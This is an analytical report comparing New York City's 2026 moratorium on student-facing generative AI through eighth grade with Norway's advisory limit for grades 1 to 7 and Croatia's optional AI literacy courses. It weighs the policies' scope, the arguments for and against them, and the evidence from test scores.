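# Norway's primary-school AI restriction and Croatia's AI courses compared with New York's 2026 moratorium

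## New York's one-year moratorium and the comparison with Norway and Croatia

On 19 June 2026, Norway's government advised schools that pupils in grades 1 to 7 should generally not have access to generative AI. On 1 September, the Croatian Academic and Research Network (CARNET), a public body, completed a set of optional AI courses for pupils from grade 5 to the end of secondary school. On 2 September, New York City suspended the use of generative AI for one year for pupils through eighth grade. Within days, news outlets were comparing New York's decision with Norway's and calling both bans.

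Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or other content on request. When pupils use it themselves, school officials call it student-facing AI. New York treats teachers' use, such as having a chatbot draft a lesson plan, separately. Learning with AI means using a tool to do or practise schoolwork in any subject, as when a ten-year-old asks a chatbot to explain fractions. Learning about AI means taking lessons on how it works, where it fails and what risks it carries, which doesn't require using an AI tool. The knowledge and judgement these lessons aim to teach are called AI literacy. A school can therefore ban pupils from using chatbots and still offer a course about them.

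Grade numbers correspond to slightly different ages in the three systems. The Norwegian ages below come from Solsvik's Reuters report, *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026). The others are the usual ages for each grade, which can shift by a year depending on a child's birthday. New York's range begins unusually early, with 2-K, which K-12 Dive describes as a preschool programme for two-year-olds.

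| System | Stage | Usual ages |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | 2-K to kindergarten | 2 to 5 |
| New York City | Grades 1 to 8 | 6 to 14 |
| New York City | Grades 9 to 12 (high school) | 14 to 18 |
| Norway | Grades 1 to 7 | 6 to 13 |
| Norway | Grades 8 to 10 (lower secondary) | 14 to 16 |
| Norway | Upper secondary | 17 to 19 |
| Croatia | Grades 1 to 4 (primary) | 6 to 10 |
| Croatia | Grades 5 to 8 (primary) | 11 to 14 |
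| Croatia | Secondary, years 1 to 4 | 15 to 18 |

Seventh-graders in Norway and New York are about the same age, so New York's cutoff is one school year later than Norway's. Croatian pupils can begin the first of their country's AI courses at about 11, since CARNET (2025) wrote it for grades 5 and 6. Both the Norwegian advice and the New York rule still apply at that age.

The authorities also hold different powers. New York's schools form one city district under the mayor, an arrangement the state legislature has to renew, as Particle.news noted in *Kamar Samuels Takes Helm of NYC Schools, Prioritizes Integration and Literacy*. A decision at City Hall therefore binds every school the district runs. In Norway, municipalities run primary and lower secondary schools, and the national Directorate for Education and Training issues guidance to them. A proposal before the Norwegian parliament called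 for more state money for printed textbooks and for the government to make sure that municipalities bought them, which suggests that municipalities have some discretion over such purchases. Croatian schools answer to a national ministry. CARNET wrote the AI courses as part of the BrAIn project and tells teachers that the courses are "neither an obligation nor a limitation". The project runs from 2023 to 2029, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Application of Artificial Intelligence-Based Digital Technologies in Education*.

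### What the New York rule covers

For the 2026–27 school year, no New York City public school may use software with student-facing generative AI in any grade from 2-K through eighth. The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of the system's enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The city announced it eight days before school began on 10 September, according to PoliticsNY's *AI gets a timeout* (2026). The moratorium applies only to generative AI. New York City Public Schools also counts pattern-finding and prediction as AI in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, its page explaining the rule to families, but does not restrict them. The city is also switching off the AI features in about 38 programs that schools already had.

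One prohibition bars pupils in every grade, including high school, from using companion chatbots, the kind that offer emotional or mental-health support. In *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*, an analysis for the civic-technology group BetaNYC, Hidalgo (2026) called this the widest and least discussed part of the policy.

The rules for high-school pupils are otherwise looser. All must complete two 45-minute modules on AI literacy during the year, which cover how AI works, data privacy, bias and appropriate use of AI in school. Pupils on career pathways, such as Career and Technical Education, may use the AI tools their future trade requires, under a teacher's supervision, and take a longer literacy course. Up to 50,000 pupils in general-education classes, about 5 percent of the public-school population, may each join only one of five pilots. A high school may run the pilots in at most five classes.

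| Pilot | What pupils do with it | Limit for each pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Close reading and use of evidence in English classes | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Maths practice with step-by-step coaching | 20 minutes a week, never as homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Guided practice on texts or videos the teacher selects | 10 to 20 minutes, once or twice a week |
| Playlab | Assignments in several subjects, including checks of AI output for bias | 45 minutes a week, two assignments a term |
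| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Semester-long projects on community problems | One class period a week |

Mayor Zohran Mamdani stressed that none of the five is a chatbot and that the city is not bringing ChatGPT or Claude into its curricula. He set an overall limit of 45 minutes a week, according to the transcript, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026).

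At all ages, the rule exempts assistive technology that a pupil receives through an Individualized Education Plan, the legally binding plan for a child with a disability, or through a 504 Plan, a related form of support. It also exempts the tools that pupils still learning English need. Asked for examples, Ailish Brady, the mayor's senior adviser for education, named eye-tracking software, which lets pupils with severe cerebral palsy write whole papers, and an app that translates between teachers, pupils and parents. But eye tracking is not generative AI by the city's own definition, and Brady mentioned it as an exemption from the limits on screen time. It is therefore not entirely clear which generative tools a fifth-grader with a disability may use.

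Those screen-time limits were part of the same package. Pupils through second grade get no individual time on a computer or tablet in class. The city recommends at most 30 minutes a day for third to fifth grade and 45 minutes for sixth to eighth. Teachers may still use a screen with a whole class or a small group, and tests, remote-instruction days, e-books, robotics and coding do not count toward the limits.

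Teachers may still use approved AI tools to plan lessons, translate and write messages. They may not use AI to grade, monitor behaviour, or decide on a pupil's placement, promotion or graduation. Only qualified staff may counsel a pupil or handle a crisis.

A new body, the Technology in Schools Coalition, is to judge the results. It includes pupils, teachers, parents, elected officials, advocates, union partners and outside experts, and its recommendations are due in April 2027, before the school year ends. It is unclear how much evidence the coalition will have. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that city officials had admitted to having little hard data on how much AI schools were using, so the coalition starts without a good baseline. The school system has mentioned only a "limited evaluation plan" for the pilots, which are all in high schools. Because the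 moratorium takes generative AI away from nearly all younger pupils at once, the year will provide no direct comparison between ten-year-olds who used a supervised tool and those who did not.

### From a yellow light to a pause

The rule replaced a much more permissive policy from the same administration. On 24 March 2026, New York City Public Schools (2026) released its first guidance on AI, which used a traffic-light system. *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) reported that decisions about grades, discipline and special-education plans were red, while lesson planning was green. Pupils' own use was yellow, which left teachers to decide with caution when a child could use AI and for what.

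The AI Moratorium (AIM) Coalition, a group of parents and teachers, formed in the autumn of 2025. Its petition, by Haimson, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, asked for a two-year halt. In April 2026 the child-advocacy group Fairplay separately called on schools across the United States and Canada to go five years without student-facing generative AI from pre-school to twelfth grade. Fairplay's *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026) reports that the signers included 120 organisations and 142 experts. On 16 April, children and parents delivered the New York petition, with nearly 2,000 signatures, and Fairplay's letter to City Hall (Class Size Matters, 2026).

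By 10 June, 29 of the 51 City Council members had signed a letter of their own, according to GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026). They objected that the March guidance had not engaged parents and teachers enough or addressed pupils' data privacy. Before the summer break, Schools Chancellor Kamar Samuels said he was rethinking the policy and told principals to stop buying software. He conceded that the March draft had "missed the mark", Mills Rodrigo reports in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026).

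The council members, like the AIM Coalition, had wanted a two-year moratorium. Mamdani said he settled on one year because the city needed a fixed period after which it could look at the results and then extend or amend the moratorium.

### The argument for waiting

Mamdani and Samuels based their case on how young children learn and said little about any particular product. They argued that children need teachers, classmates and hard problems to work through on their own, and that software that supplies the answer removes the part of the exercise that teaches them. Samuels, a former teacher, gave the examples of a first-grader sounding out a word and an eighth-grader solving for x, and said, "That struggle isn't a flaw in the system — it is learning."

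Mamdani justified the age limit by comparing AI to cooking, saying that a six-year-old is too young to slice an onion or use a stove, while a sixteen-year-old is mature enough to learn. This is a reasonable argument for setting a limit somewhere, but it doesn't show that the limit should be the end of eighth grade, which is simply where middle school ends in New York and where a rule is easiest to administer.

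Mamdani's argument depends largely on who has the burden of proof. He said, "I have yet to see a study showing that AI is beneficial" for elementary and middle-school pupils, excluding research funded by companies with something to sell. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* describes more mixed findings from research in general. In some studies AI tutors improved learning, while others link AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. But Mamdani's argument does not require proof of harm, because if sellers must show a benefit before their products enter classrooms, thin evidence is enough reason to wait.

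Fairplay takes the same principle further. Emily Cherkin, a teacher and author who signed its statement, compared AI in schools to a drug that a children's hospital would never prescribe just because it had potential. Fairplay wants AI products kept out of schools until they improve learning without doing pupils' thinking for them, protect privacy, never replace a teacher, cannot be used to cheat and are absolutely safe. No textbook or calculator could meet the last two conditions, so a pause that ends only when a product meets them would in practice be permanent, whatever its stated length.

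Fairplay's fuller statement, *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026), adds that children learn to regulate their emotions and see other points of view by dealing with people, and that a chatbot posing as a friend or mentor takes up some of that time. The New York petition puts more emphasis on privacy, citing Amira, a reading tutor that records children's voices. It says parents cannot find out what happens to the recordings. Haimson also objects to the electricity and water that data centres consume. That objection applies equally to teachers' use of AI for lesson planning, which the city did not restrict.

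Comparisons with smartphones recur throughout the debate. State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former middle-school maths teacher, said New York had gathered more than a decade of evidence on phones and social media before it acted, and he was glad it would not wait another decade to act on AI. The petition likewise calls the phone ban a success that came ten years late.

Several people who had campaigned for a pause found this one too weak. Kelly Clancy of Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces told Klein, for *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (2026), that the screen-time figures after second grade were "easily ignored recommendations" and that the pilots would make high-school pupils guinea pigs. Others in the AIM Coalition were more positive. Kyle DeAngelis, who teaches third grade in Harlem, was "overall very pleased", though the coalition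 still objected to the pilots and to the lack of metrics for judging tools. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher, wanted more restrictions for teenagers because they use chatbots as free therapy. The ban on companion chatbots partly addresses that worry, at least on school devices. Fairplay, in its *Statement on NYC Public Schools AI Policy* (2026), objected that there were too many exceptions and asked for a second year.

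### The argument that the pause withholds something children need

The critics on the other side have different objections. Some want schools rebuilt around AI. Gioino (2026), in *Mamdani to New York City kids*, names the investor Bill Ackman, who promotes Alpha School, a private network that packs academic teaching into two hours a day of AI tutoring and charges close to $65,000 a year in New York. Gioino also cites an open letter in which more than 250 chief executives called for compulsory computer science and AI education. The letter concerned high schools, however, where New York City now requires AI lessons. The executives may well think the required 90 minutes a year is far too little, but their letter does not cover ten-year-olds. Other critics, according to The National (2026), likened the moratorium to the "calculator panic" of the 1970s and 1980s, when parents and educators worried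 about allowing calculators in class.

Jean-Claude Brizard called the move a "knee-jerk reaction" while details were still emerging. Brizard is a former New York teacher and principal who now heads Digital Promise, a nonprofit that works on technology and equity. He argued that children in middle- and upper-income families will learn to use AI at home, so a school that withholds it until ninth grade holds back only poor children.

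Richard Buery, who runs the anti-poverty charity Robin Hood (2026), gave the most detailed criticism. He shared the city's concern about productive struggle and did not want chatbots to write pupils' papers. He gave small, supervised examples of what the city was giving up: 15-minute evening lessons for parents to use with their child, translated into the family's language, and immediate feedback to teachers on how well pupils had understood a text. Schools that had tried such tools carefully would have to stop, and the city would learn nothing more from them. He also feared that children who were not taught to use AI appropriately would be more likely to misuse it at home, especially if the adults there had no experience with it either. He overstated the moratorium's scope by calling it a ban "without exceptions", since it has exceptions, which he welcomed a few paragraphs later.

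Samuels accepts that pupils must be ready for a world full of AI, and says that high school is the time to prepare them. A child who was in fifth grade in September 2026 loses one year of classroom use under the present rule and has three more years before high school. If the pause really ends after a year, it seems unlikely to leave a lasting gap in job skills, particularly since AI tools will have changed greatly by the time that child looks for work. The objection about job skills would be stronger if the city renewed the moratorium year after year, which Mamdani has left open.

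Both sides are concerned about inequality. Brizard fears that poor children will go without AI. Fairplay warns that schools with less money get less safe versions of the products and rely on AI "tutors", while well-funded schools have human teachers. Both outcomes could occur in different schools, and neither Brizard nor Fairplay offered New York figures showing which is more common.

Buery's point about home use got the weakest reply. When a reporter asked about pupils who cheat with AI at home, Samuels said the city would keep supporting teachers and the policy would start conversations with parents, as the phone ban had. That answer included no plan to teach children. As Hidalgo noticed, the announcement describes no AI literacy modules below ninth grade, and the published policy does not appear to add any other lessons about AI for those grades. Even among supporters there was some confusion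 about this, as the city's press release quotes Council Member Gale Brewer praising "age-appropriate AI literacy in K–8". The moratorium would not prevent such lessons, because a class can discuss how a chatbot makes things up without using one.

Julie Samuels, who heads the technology industry group Tech:NYC, gave a mostly friendly statement in the city's press release. But she wanted more than an hour a week of career-related AI for high-school pupils, and thought that strong safeguards should make some age-appropriate learning possible "even at younger grades". She sits on the body that will advise on what comes next.

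### Where the comparison came from

The technology news site The Next Web first compared New York with Norway in *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did*, published just after Mamdani's announcement. Lahiri repeated the comparison a day later in *Before New York City, Norway had already banned AI in schools*, written for Euronews.

The two announcements were 75 days apart, somewhat less than "three months", and the measures took effect within weeks of each other, Norway's with the new school year in late August and New York's on 10 September. Lahiri also wrote that New York had followed Europe's lead. That is doubtful, because the parents' petition, the April rally and the council members' letter all came before the Norwegian government's announcement on 19 June, and Mamdani cited New York State's ban on phones in schools as the precedent.

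The policies also differ in scale. New York City has more inhabitants than Norway, but its moratorium applies to only one school district, and other American districts do not have to follow it. The United States has no national rule, and its president signed an executive order in 2025 to bring more AI into classrooms. On the same day as Mamdani's announcement, Los Angeles went further and suspended generative AI on school devices for all of its roughly 378,000 pupils, also for one year.

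The Next Web used the parallel mainly to make a point about European law. The European Union's AI Act regulates systems that institutions use on pupils, such as software for deciding admissions or monitoring exams, but does not cover chatbots that write pupils' essays. The article concludes that limits on children's use come from education ministries and national parliaments. However, Norway is not an EU member, and the article does not mention Croatia, which is. CARNET (2026) had completed its Croatian series the day before Mamdani spoke, with a course for the last two years of secondary school. With Croatia included, the European pattern looks much less like a general move toward restrictions.

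The Next Web also wrote that Norway had done "the same nationally", but correctly observed that New York was removing software rather than issuing guidance. Norway had issued guidance, which *In Norway, the government has restricted the use of AI*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, calls "recommendations".

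## Norway's advice to keep AI from pupils through grade 7

Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre announced the Norwegian recommendation on 19 June 2026, at his half-yearly press conference and on the last day of parliament's spring session. His government had asked the Directorate for Education and Training, known as Udir, to send schools national recommendations on AI. It also set three requirements for their content, which the news agency NTB listed in Digi.no's *Klar beskjed fra regjeringen* ("Clear message from the government"). In close translation they are:

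- In grades 1 to 7, schools shall mainly not give pupils access to AI.
- In grades 8 to 10, schools can use AI gradually and cautiously, provided that teachers have acquired sufficient competence before pupils get training and access.
- In upper secondary school, pupils should learn appropriate use of AI, as preparation for working life and further study.

The requirement for the youngest pupils uses the verb *skal* (shall), while the one for upper secondary uses only *bør* (should). *Skal* is firm language for a recommendation and may help to explain the headlines that followed.

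The advice for grades 1 to 7 covers what schools provide, so it does not apply to a nine-year-old who does her homework with a chatbot on a parent's phone. The word "mainly" (*i all hovedsak*) also allows exceptions. Education Minister Kari Nessa Nordtun said that pupils who need AI-based tools in their lessons would still get them. She added that good AI, used well, can promote learning in some situations, such as language teaching and individually adapted teaching. The Directorate was to look into those uses as well. New York ties its exemption for disabled pupils to a legally binding plan for each child. Nordtun named no comparable document and did not say who decides whether a pupil needs a tool.

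The government was also a little unclear about which software it had in mind. Its three requirements refer to AI in general, whereas Støre's argument concerned generative AI. Taken literally, the advice would cover a maths program that picks the next exercise based on a pupil's earlier answers. But Digi.no's *Kunnskapsministeren ber skoler forby KI-briller* (2026), an NTB story from 22 August, reported the government's line for grades 1 to 7 as mainly no access to generative AI. The government probably meant generative AI all along.

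The Norwegian government's condition for using generative AI in grades 8 to 10 was that teachers be trained first. English-language reports gave a different condition. Stan (2026), in *Norway is banning generative AI in elementary schools starting this autumn*, wrote that pupils aged 14 to 16 could use the tools only under a teacher's supervision, and Developments Today's *Norway tightens school rules on generative AI* also mentioned supervision. A class supervised by an untrained teacher would meet the condition in the English reports but not the one in the Norwegian text.

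The government left it to the Directorate to describe what a teacher needs to know before using AI in class. Until the Directorate does so, lower secondary schools have no national standard for judging whether their teachers are ready. The Directorate already had a 2024 training package for teachers, school leaders and school owners, *Kompetansepakke om kunstig intelligens i skolen*, which covers teaching, assessment, privacy, information security and the adaptation of AI tools to pupils' ages. Nordtun said that the government had to expand and improve what the Directorate offered.

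Nordtun also said that pupils must learn about AI, but that children up to lower secondary school do not need to use it themselves until they have the most important skills. The Norwegian recommendation therefore restricts the use of AI for learning, not teaching about AI. However, the three requirements do not include any lessons on AI for grades 1 to 7, so a school that taught its fifth-graders nothing about it would still comply.

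### Why "near ban" overstates the measure

Støre's government passed no law against AI in primary schools. Reuters called the measure a "near ban" in the story by Solsvik, and the South China Morning Post's *Norway enacts near AI ban for junior school pupils* (2026) carried the same story under a headline that suggested legislation. Stan went further and wrote that Norway would "bar" children aged 6 to 13 from using the tools at school. Elster's (2026) headline for the public broadcaster NRK, *Støre vil ha KI ut av barneskolen* ("Støre wants AI out of primary school"), was also blunt, but it fairly described his aim. Elster quoted him calling the measures "clear recommendations".

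The government did use binding rules for digital devices, which it announced on the same day. On 19 June the Directorate emailed municipalities and schools to say that, from 1 August, every subject curriculum would require schools to be especially cautious with digital devices in grades 1 to 4 and not to let them dominate teaching (Udir, 2026). Norwegian curricula have the force of regulations, so schools have to follow them. Støre also proposed a legal guarantee that primary and lower secondary schools have access to printed teaching materials.

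| Subject | Grades | Instrument | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils' access to AI | 1 to 7 | National recommendation | Advisory |
| Digital devices | 1 to 4 | National curriculum, from 1 August 2026 | Binding |
| Printed teaching materials | 1 to 10 | Proposed law | Binding if parliament passes it |
| AI glasses | All | Local rules of conduct, at the minister's request | Binding where adopted |

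The AI advice is quite specific, but schools don't have to follow it. The curriculum change is compulsory, though its wording is so vague that a school could use tablets every day and still argue that they did not dominate. In grades 1 to 4, the curriculum change reinforces the advice because a pupil needs a device to reach a chatbot. Only the advice applies in grades 5 to 7, when children write longer texts and have more reason to ask a chatbot for help.

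Advice can still be binding locally. Fjord, a small municipality in western Norway, had earlier adopted guidelines for KIKI, an AI service intended for the middle grades of primary school and for lower secondary. The municipality presented KIKI as a safe alternative to commercial products, saying it stores no personal data and gives all pupils equal access. The same guidelines require teachers and school leaders to follow the Directorate's advice on AI, so the national recommendation would become an instruction to staff in Fjord and conflict with the municipality's plan to offer KIKI before grade 8. A municipality without such a clause could keep its tool, and the government's three requirements include no penalty for doing so.

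Universal-Sci's *Norway to restrict primary school pupils' use of AI* reported that the government wanted the recommendations out before schools reopened in the autumn. On 22 August, as term began, Nordtun asked municipalities and schools in a Facebook post to ban Meta's glasses and other AI glasses in their rules of conduct. She wrote that pupils should not have to wonder whether someone was filming or recording them. Kommunal Rapport's *KI-briller blir forbudt i Oslo-skolen* (2026) reported on 10 September that Oslo had decided on such a ban while the government was still considering its own measures.

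Oslo's decision shows that a municipality can act quickly, but it is weak evidence about chatbots. Glasses that film classmates are mainly a privacy problem, and few teachers are likely to have built lessons around them. Withdrawing a writing tool that a school already uses is harder. Denmark, like Norway, has chosen advice over law. Its guidelines of November 2026 advise against pupils using generative AI before grade 7 but are not a general ban, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Minister* (2026).

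### What the Directorate advised before

Two years earlier, Udir had asked for particular caution with younger children in *Råd om kunstig intelligens i skolen*, last revised in February 2024, but left the judgement to schools and their owners. It also wrote that schools, like working life, would have to change because of AI, and acknowledged that practice, research and law would lag behind the technology.

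The Directorate went further in a June 2024 article on adapting AI to pupils' ages, which distinguished between regulating access by age and maturity and adapting the technology itself for teaching. A chatbot that gives hints but withholds answers would be an example of the latter. Under a heading about shielding the youngest pupils, the Directorate told school owners to assess whether offering AI to pupils was appropriate at all. But it also saw many opportunities in generative AI and thought it important for pupils to learn to use it competently. By November, the Directorate was arguing in *Hvorfor må skolene jobbe med KI?* ("Why must schools work with AI?") that schools had to prepare pupils for a society that AI was changing, including by teaching them practical skills with the tools.

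Under the 2024 advice, a municipality could give ten-year-olds a chatbot if it judged the tool suitable for them. The advice announced in June 2026 is that ten-year-olds should normally not use such tools, however well someone has adapted them, and that practical AI skills can wait until grade 8. Until that announcement, the Directorate's general page, *Kunstig intelligens i skolen* (Udir), said only that all teaching must suit pupils' age and maturity, which a teacher could cite for or against almost any use of AI.

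While municipalities were making these judgements, AI became common in primary schools. In a survey that the research firm ideas2evidence conducted for the Ministry of Education and the Directorate in the autumn of 2025, 65 percent of primary school leaders and 89 percent of lower secondary school leaders said their pupils used AI (*Spørsmål til Skole-Norge høsten 2025*, 2026).

These are percentages of schools, so the share of children using AI could be much smaller than 65 percent. A head whose seventh-graders once wrote a poem with a chatbot could give the same answer as a head whose pupils use one every day. The figures also don't show how much of the use involved tools the school supplied, which is the only use the recommendation can directly affect. They do suggest that, to follow the new advice, many primary schools would have to stop something they already allow. New York officials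 had little data of even this rough kind.

Because AI was developing rapidly, the Directorate also commissioned the same firm to interview school leaders about how they were handling the change. The resulting study, *Kunstig intelligens i skolen* (Marti, Rønning and Johansen, 2026), was published in the month of Støre's announcement and describes the leaders' experiences and assessments. Such interviews can explain why one head buys a tool and another blocks it, but they cannot establish how many pupils use AI or whether those pupils learn less.

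### A unanimous vote and two opposite complaints

Pressure for national rules had been building for some time. In January 2026 Helle Christin Nyhuus, who leads Lektorlaget, a union mainly for teachers with master's degrees, told NTB that the authorities had let things go much too far without acting. She said her union had been asking for cooperation and political action from the start.

The Conservative party, Høyre, then proposed that parliament ask the government to ensure "clear and age-appropriate guidelines" for the use of AI in schools. Parliament adopted the proposal unanimously in May. The text did not mention an age or a grade, so members could vote for it whether they wanted chatbots kept out of primary schools or wanted schools to teach ten-year-olds how to use them. The vote is therefore evidence of broad support for national guidelines, but much weaker evidence of support for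 the grade 7 limit, which the government chose.

Ola Svenneby, deputy leader of Høyre, called the announcement "surprisingly passive". He said the Office of the Auditor General had just severely criticised Norwegian school policy, and the government had responded with three proposals that parliament had already adopted, without addressing the fundamental problems in schools. Parliament had indeed acted first on AI, asking for guidelines a month earlier, but the government turned that general request into a specific limit.

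The leader of Utdanningsforbundet, the largest teachers' union, welcomed clearer national guidelines and looked forward to helping shape them, but said that taking AI away from every primary pupil looked "very intrusive" at first sight. He added that when children should start learning about AI was still open to discussion. Nordtun had said in the announcement that she wanted pupils to learn about AI without using it, but she had not said at what age those lessons should start.

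The statements from Lektorlaget and Utdanningsforbundet don't establish that the two unions disagreed about the recommendation. Nyhuus spoke five months before the announcement and asked for action in general, so it is hard to tell from her words what she thought of a limit at grade 7. Svenneby weighed the advice against everything that was wrong with Norwegian schools, while Utdanningsforbundet compared it with what teachers were already doing in class.

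The proposal on printed books belonged to the same programme. Støre called it a clear signal to municipalities to give physical books higher priority. He also promised curricula that would state more clearly what pupils must learn, so that teachers could concentrate on how to teach it, and he wanted more subjects to include arithmetic. Elster's report noted that Labour had 28 percent of the vote and governed in a minority. A law on books would therefore need support from other parties, while the AI recommendations needed only an instruction to the Directorate.

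### The argument for basic skills first

Støre said that the purpose of primary school is to teach children to read, write and do arithmetic, and that uncritical use of generative AI increases the risk that they skip important stages in learning. For example, a pupil who has a chatbot summarise a story does not practise picking out what matters. Støre said that research supported his view, but trials of AI in teaching have had mixed results, which depend largely on whether the tool gives pupils the answer.

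Nordtun justified treating young children differently by saying that the youngest pupils lack the knowledge, critical reflection and self-regulation to use AI well. A child needs to know something about volcanoes to notice that a chatbot's paragraph about them is wrong. Children also need the habit of doubting a fluent answer in order to check it, and the self-control to try a hard problem before asking for the solution. Nordtun wanted children to build good relationships with their teacher and classmates, too, before they began to use AI.

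Nordtun's claim that a seven-year-old cannot yet learn to use AI critically, at least not well enough, fills a gap in Støre's argument. Without it, the obvious remedy for uncritical use would be to teach critical use. The claim is plausible for a seven-year-old but less obvious for a 12-year-old. It also applies mostly to children working alone, because when a teacher types the question and the class looks for mistakes in the answer, the teacher supplies the judgement the pupils lack. The word "mainly" may leave room for such a lesson, and whether it counts as giving pupils access is the sort of detail the government left to the Directorate.

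Third, Nordtun said that Norway must not repeat the mistake it made when schools uncritically introduced digital devices to the youngest pupils. Støre likewise thought that earlier governments had given digital media too much weight, according to The Decoder's *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools*. A background note for a government committee, Regjeringen.no's *Teknologi og omstilling* (2025), had already discussed the criticism that the spread of tablets was a headless experiment with little state direction.

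The tablet comparison is a good argument for caution. A school that has bought devices, trained its staff and stopped buying books cannot easily go back, so it makes sense to ask for evidence before the purchase. But the comparison supports waiting for evidence more than a limit at any particular age. It also fits poorly with the government's decision to issue only advice. If the problem with tablets was that the state left municipalities to manage on their own, advice that they may decline is a mild correction.

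Grade level is also not a reliable measure of skill. Nordtun wanted children to master the basics before they use AI, but NTB reported that one in four Norwegian pupils reads below the minimum the OECD considers necessary for further education and work. Those pupils do not become ready for AI by moving up to grade 8, and many sixth-graders already read better than they do. Age limits are much easier to run than individual tests of readiness, which is a good reason to use them. However, weak readers in lower secondary school may need as much protection as the advice gives to primary pupils, but the government's condition for grades 8 to 10 concerns their teachers' competence.

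### What the falling test scores can show

Støre connected the recommendation to Norway's results in two international studies. PISA, which the OECD runs, tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. PIRLS tests reading among younger children, who in Norway are fifth-graders. After describing the danger of AI, Støre said that school results were falling at the same time and that the government was acting to turn this around.

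The results had fallen. Norway's average PISA score in reading went from 513 points in 2015 to 499 in 2018 and 477 in 2022. The mathematics average barely changed between 2015 and 2018, then dropped from 501 in 2018 to 468 in 2022. The PIRLS average fell from 559 in 2016 to 539 in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after pupils had taken all of these tests, so chatbots cannot have started the decline. Støre himself dated it to about 2015, according to Developments Today.

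AI could still have made the results worse since 2022, and a country with many weak readers has more reason than others to avoid a tool that might let children read less. The test scores therefore support caution, but not the promise to turn the results around, because removing AI would not fix whatever was lowering scores before 2022. The curriculum changes and printed books are at least aimed at older problems, as was the restriction on smartphones in schools, which the government introduced in 2024.

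Croatia's scores suggest that these declines were not inevitable. Its PISA average in mathematics was 464 in 2018 and 463 in 2022, and its reading average fell only from 479 to 475, although Croatian teenagers also had smartphones and lived through the pandemic. The difference between the countries must have other causes, and AI in classrooms cannot be one of them, because neither country had chatbots in its schools at the time.

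Norwegian 15-year-olds' reading weakened further in the 2025 PISA results, published in September 2026. *Pisa-nedturen* (Bucher, 2026) reported screen use, changed reading habits and less reading practice as possible explanations. Teachers wanted parents to read more with their children at home. AI may also have contributed, because this was the first round to test pupils who could have used ChatGPT for more than two years. A national average cannot separate AI's effect from that of phones, social media or a shortage of books.

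School marks, by contrast, rose slightly. Bucher (2026) reported in *10.-klassingene fikk litt bedre karakterer* that pupils leaving grade 10 in 2026 averaged 42.4 points, up from the year before. A pupil's points are the average of their final marks, on a scale from 1 to 6, multiplied by ten. Teachers set most of those marks, partly based on work done during the year, some of which a chatbot could have improved. PISA gives all pupils the same kind of supervised test, so it is the better guide to reading skill. The rise in marks shows that not every measure has fallen, but it is weak evidence of recovery.

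Even the 2025 PISA results provide almost no evidence about AI's effect on the age group that the recommendation covers. Norwegian children start school in the year they turn six, and the pupils who took the test were born in 2009. They finished seventh grade in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, so any effect chatbots had on their reading came in lower secondary school or at home. The next PISA round is due in 2029 and will test children born in 2013, most of whom finished seventh grade the month Støre made his announcement. PIRLS, which tests fifth-graders in Norway, could detect a change in the primary grades much sooner.

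## Croatia's optional AI courses from grade 5 to the end of secondary school

On 1 September 2026, CARNET published its AI course for the third and fourth years of secondary school. Croatian schools can now offer AI lessons in every year from grade 5 onward, but the lessons are optional for both schools and pupils.

The headline of Poslovni dnevnik's *Više umjetne inteligencije u školama* ("More artificial intelligence in schools") announced a *kurikul* from fifth grade. Croatians use that word for both a school club's syllabus and the national curriculum, so the English translation "curriculum" can make the courses sound compulsory. The Croatian government used the phrase "first national AI curriculum" in *Navigating the AI Era* (2026), a Council of the European Union note describing BrAIn to other member states. The courses are national only in that a public body wrote them for schools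 across the country.

All the courses have the same title, *Umjetna inteligencija: od koncepta do primjene* ("Artificial intelligence: from concept to application"). CARNET wrote the first two in 2024: *Umjetna inteligencija* (2024) for primary schools and a secondary-school elective of the same name (2024). Teachers tried them out in the 2024/25 school year. The course for grades 5 and 6, CARNET's *Umjetna inteligencija* (2025), followed a year later. In April 2026, CARNET announced revised versions of the earlier courses and moved the secondary-school course down a year in *Extended editions of the curriculum "Artificial Intelligence"* (2026). That left room for the final course, CARNET's *Umjetna inteligencija* (2026).

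| First published | Grades | Format | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Primary, grades 7 and 8 | Extracurricular activity | 35 |
| April 2024 | Secondary, years 2 and 3 (since April 2026, years 1 and 2) | Elective subject | 35 |
| September 2025 | Primary, grades 5 and 6 | Extracurricular activity | 35 |
| September 2026 | Secondary, years 3 and 4 | Elective subject | 35, then 32 |

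A pupil who took every course in full would have 277 hours of lessons (seven years of 35 and one of 32), or about one a week. The BrAIn project ends in September 2029, before any pupil can finish all the courses. A child who started fifth grade in September 2025, when the first course for that age came out, will leave secondary school in 2033. Schools may keep using the courses after the project ends, but its funding for training and support will end.

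### How a school joins

A school usually needs only one interested teacher to join. CARNET's *Pitanja i odgovori korisnika vezano za javni poziv za sudjelovanje u projektu* (2025), a set of answers to teachers' questions, explains that teachers apply individually, with their head's signed consent. They can apply until the project ends, according to Bug.hr's *Kurikuli o umjetnoj inteligenciji dostupni od 5. razreda osnovne do kraja srednje*. The school then commits to teaching one complete two-year course by the time the project ends. A school that joined in autumn 2028 could still do this, because CARNET lets teachers cover a year's material in half a year.

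CARNET recommends computer science teachers for the courses but accepts anyone on the educational staff. At one primary school, an art teacher is among those in charge. OŠ Vidici's *Umjetna inteligencija* (2026) describes how the school began with grades 7 and 8 and added grades 5 and 6 a year later.

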